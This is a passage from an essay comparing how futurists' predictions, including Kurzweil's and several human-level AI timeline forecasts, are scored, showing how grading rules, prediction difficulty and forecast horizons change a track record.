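AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* points out that human-level AI would not by itself save anyone from dying, so wishful thinking might affect its predicted dates less than those for mind uploading or the singularity. Another of Kurzweil's forecasts fits this suggestion, though one example can't establish the cause. In 2001 he expected that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. The programmer Dan Luu found that by 2016 Kurzweil had moved this date to 2029, so it had slipped eighteen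 years in the fifteen years since the forecast. His date for the Turing test, which matters less to his own survival, had not moved.

### How the scoring rule changes a track record

Luu and Karnofsky both assessed futurists in 2022 and reached opposite conclusions. Karnofsky asked whether long-range AI forecasts deserve to be taken seriously. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, he reports how a research firm graded predictions from the nonfiction of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Most of the predictions looked thirty or more years ahead.

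| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Score without the unclear cases | Score if they all count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky left out the unclear cases. Luu would leave out the ambiguous ones but count near misses as misses, which would put Asimov between 35% and 44%. This choice therefore explains only a small part of the disagreement.

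Luu took his futurists from a list on Wikipedia and graded their predictions as written. He gave Kurzweil 4 out of 59, or 7%, on a list of predictions that a business partner of Kurzweil's had cited as proof of his 86% accuracy. No futurist whom Luu could score properly did better than 10%. A much larger part of the disagreement with Karnofsky comes from how strictly each grader read a statement, as the volunteers' marks for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions show:

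- Counting every mark of "true" or "weakly true" gives about 24%.
- Counting only marks of "true" gives 12%.
- Averaging the marks for each statement, then counting the statements whose average rounds to "true", gives 3 out of 105, or about 3%.

Luu prefers the last method because the volunteers chose which statements to grade, so adding up all the marks gives some statements too much weight. But averaging makes clear successes very rare. If two graders mark a statement "true" and a third can't decide, the average is only "weakly true". The scoring method also mattered when Luu graded nine predictions that the programmer Steve Yegge made in 2004. They scored 50% as written, but 78% to 89% with credit for getting the general direction right.

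A hit rate also means little unless one knows how hard the predictions were. The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his settled public bets, mostly by betting against dramatic claims. On the predictions that graders rated as difficult, Asimov got 10 out of 21 right, while Heinlein got 1 out of 17. Karnofsky admits he has no clear standard for a good score, and he rates Kurzweil's record between "mediocre" and "fine". I find Luu more convincing about Kurzweil, because the predictions he counted as correct were mostly safe, such as the absence of a huge economic collapse.

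Neither score is much evidence about the forecasts for 2029 or 2045. Luu's method would score Kurzweil's forecast the same whether an AI passed his test in 2030 or no AI ever did, although a pass in 2030 would be a remarkable success for a forecast made in 1999.

### Why some dates lapsed and others are still open

The simplest difference between the forecasts is how far away their dates were. In the first table, every unconditional forecast that allowed less than twenty years for AI or general-purpose robots has failed, and every forecast of AI that allowed more than twenty-five is still open. This is mostly because of when the forecasts were made. They were written between 1991 and 2009, so a date ten years away had to pass by 2019, while a date forty years away could not have passed yet, however bad the reasoning behind it. Long forecasts can fail too, as Good's did when the 35 years he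 allowed ended in 2000.

The time each forecast allowed for software to catch up with hardware is more informative, because it was part of the reasoning. The fastest supercomputer reached Moravec's figure for the brain in 2005 and Kurzweil's in 2011, so human-level AI is already 15 to 21 years behind the hardware. Moravec allowed almost no delay in 1978, and Yudkowsky allowed very little in 2001. Kurzweil allowed nineteen years between his brain-equivalent supercomputer and the Turing test, and Moravec's later dates allowed ten to twenty years after cheap hardware. These longer allowances count in their favor, though neither man could derive them from the hardware trend.

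Reliance on one project also seems to have mattered. Yudkowsky's plan had no other way to succeed once his design failed. Kurzweil and Moravec were also wrong about the main route to AI, but their dates did not depend on their own methods, so other people's work on neural networks could keep those dates plausible. However, the evidence can't separate this effect from the effect of how far away the predicted dates were, because all the plans that relied on one project also had short timelines.

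A forecast that covers many years is harder to rule out than one that covers few, so it deserves little credit just for not having failed yet. All three forecasts are still open, but if Vinge had considered every year from 2005 to 2030 equally likely, 22 of his 26 years, or 85% of his probability, would have passed without the event. On the same assumption, the figure for Bostrom, who argued for the first third of the century, is 79%. About half of the probability in Legg's distribution was on years that have now passed.

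If the event comes, the forecaster who gave the actual year a higher probability deserves more credit. If human-level AI arrives in 2028 and quickly becomes superhuman, Legg's 2009 distribution will have given that year about 6%. Vinge's window will have given it just under 4% if he considered each year in it equally likely, and a forecast of "some time in the next hundred years" would have given it 1%. Legg had the advantage of writing sixteen years after Vinge, but his forecast was also easier to prove wrong than one that covered the whole century.
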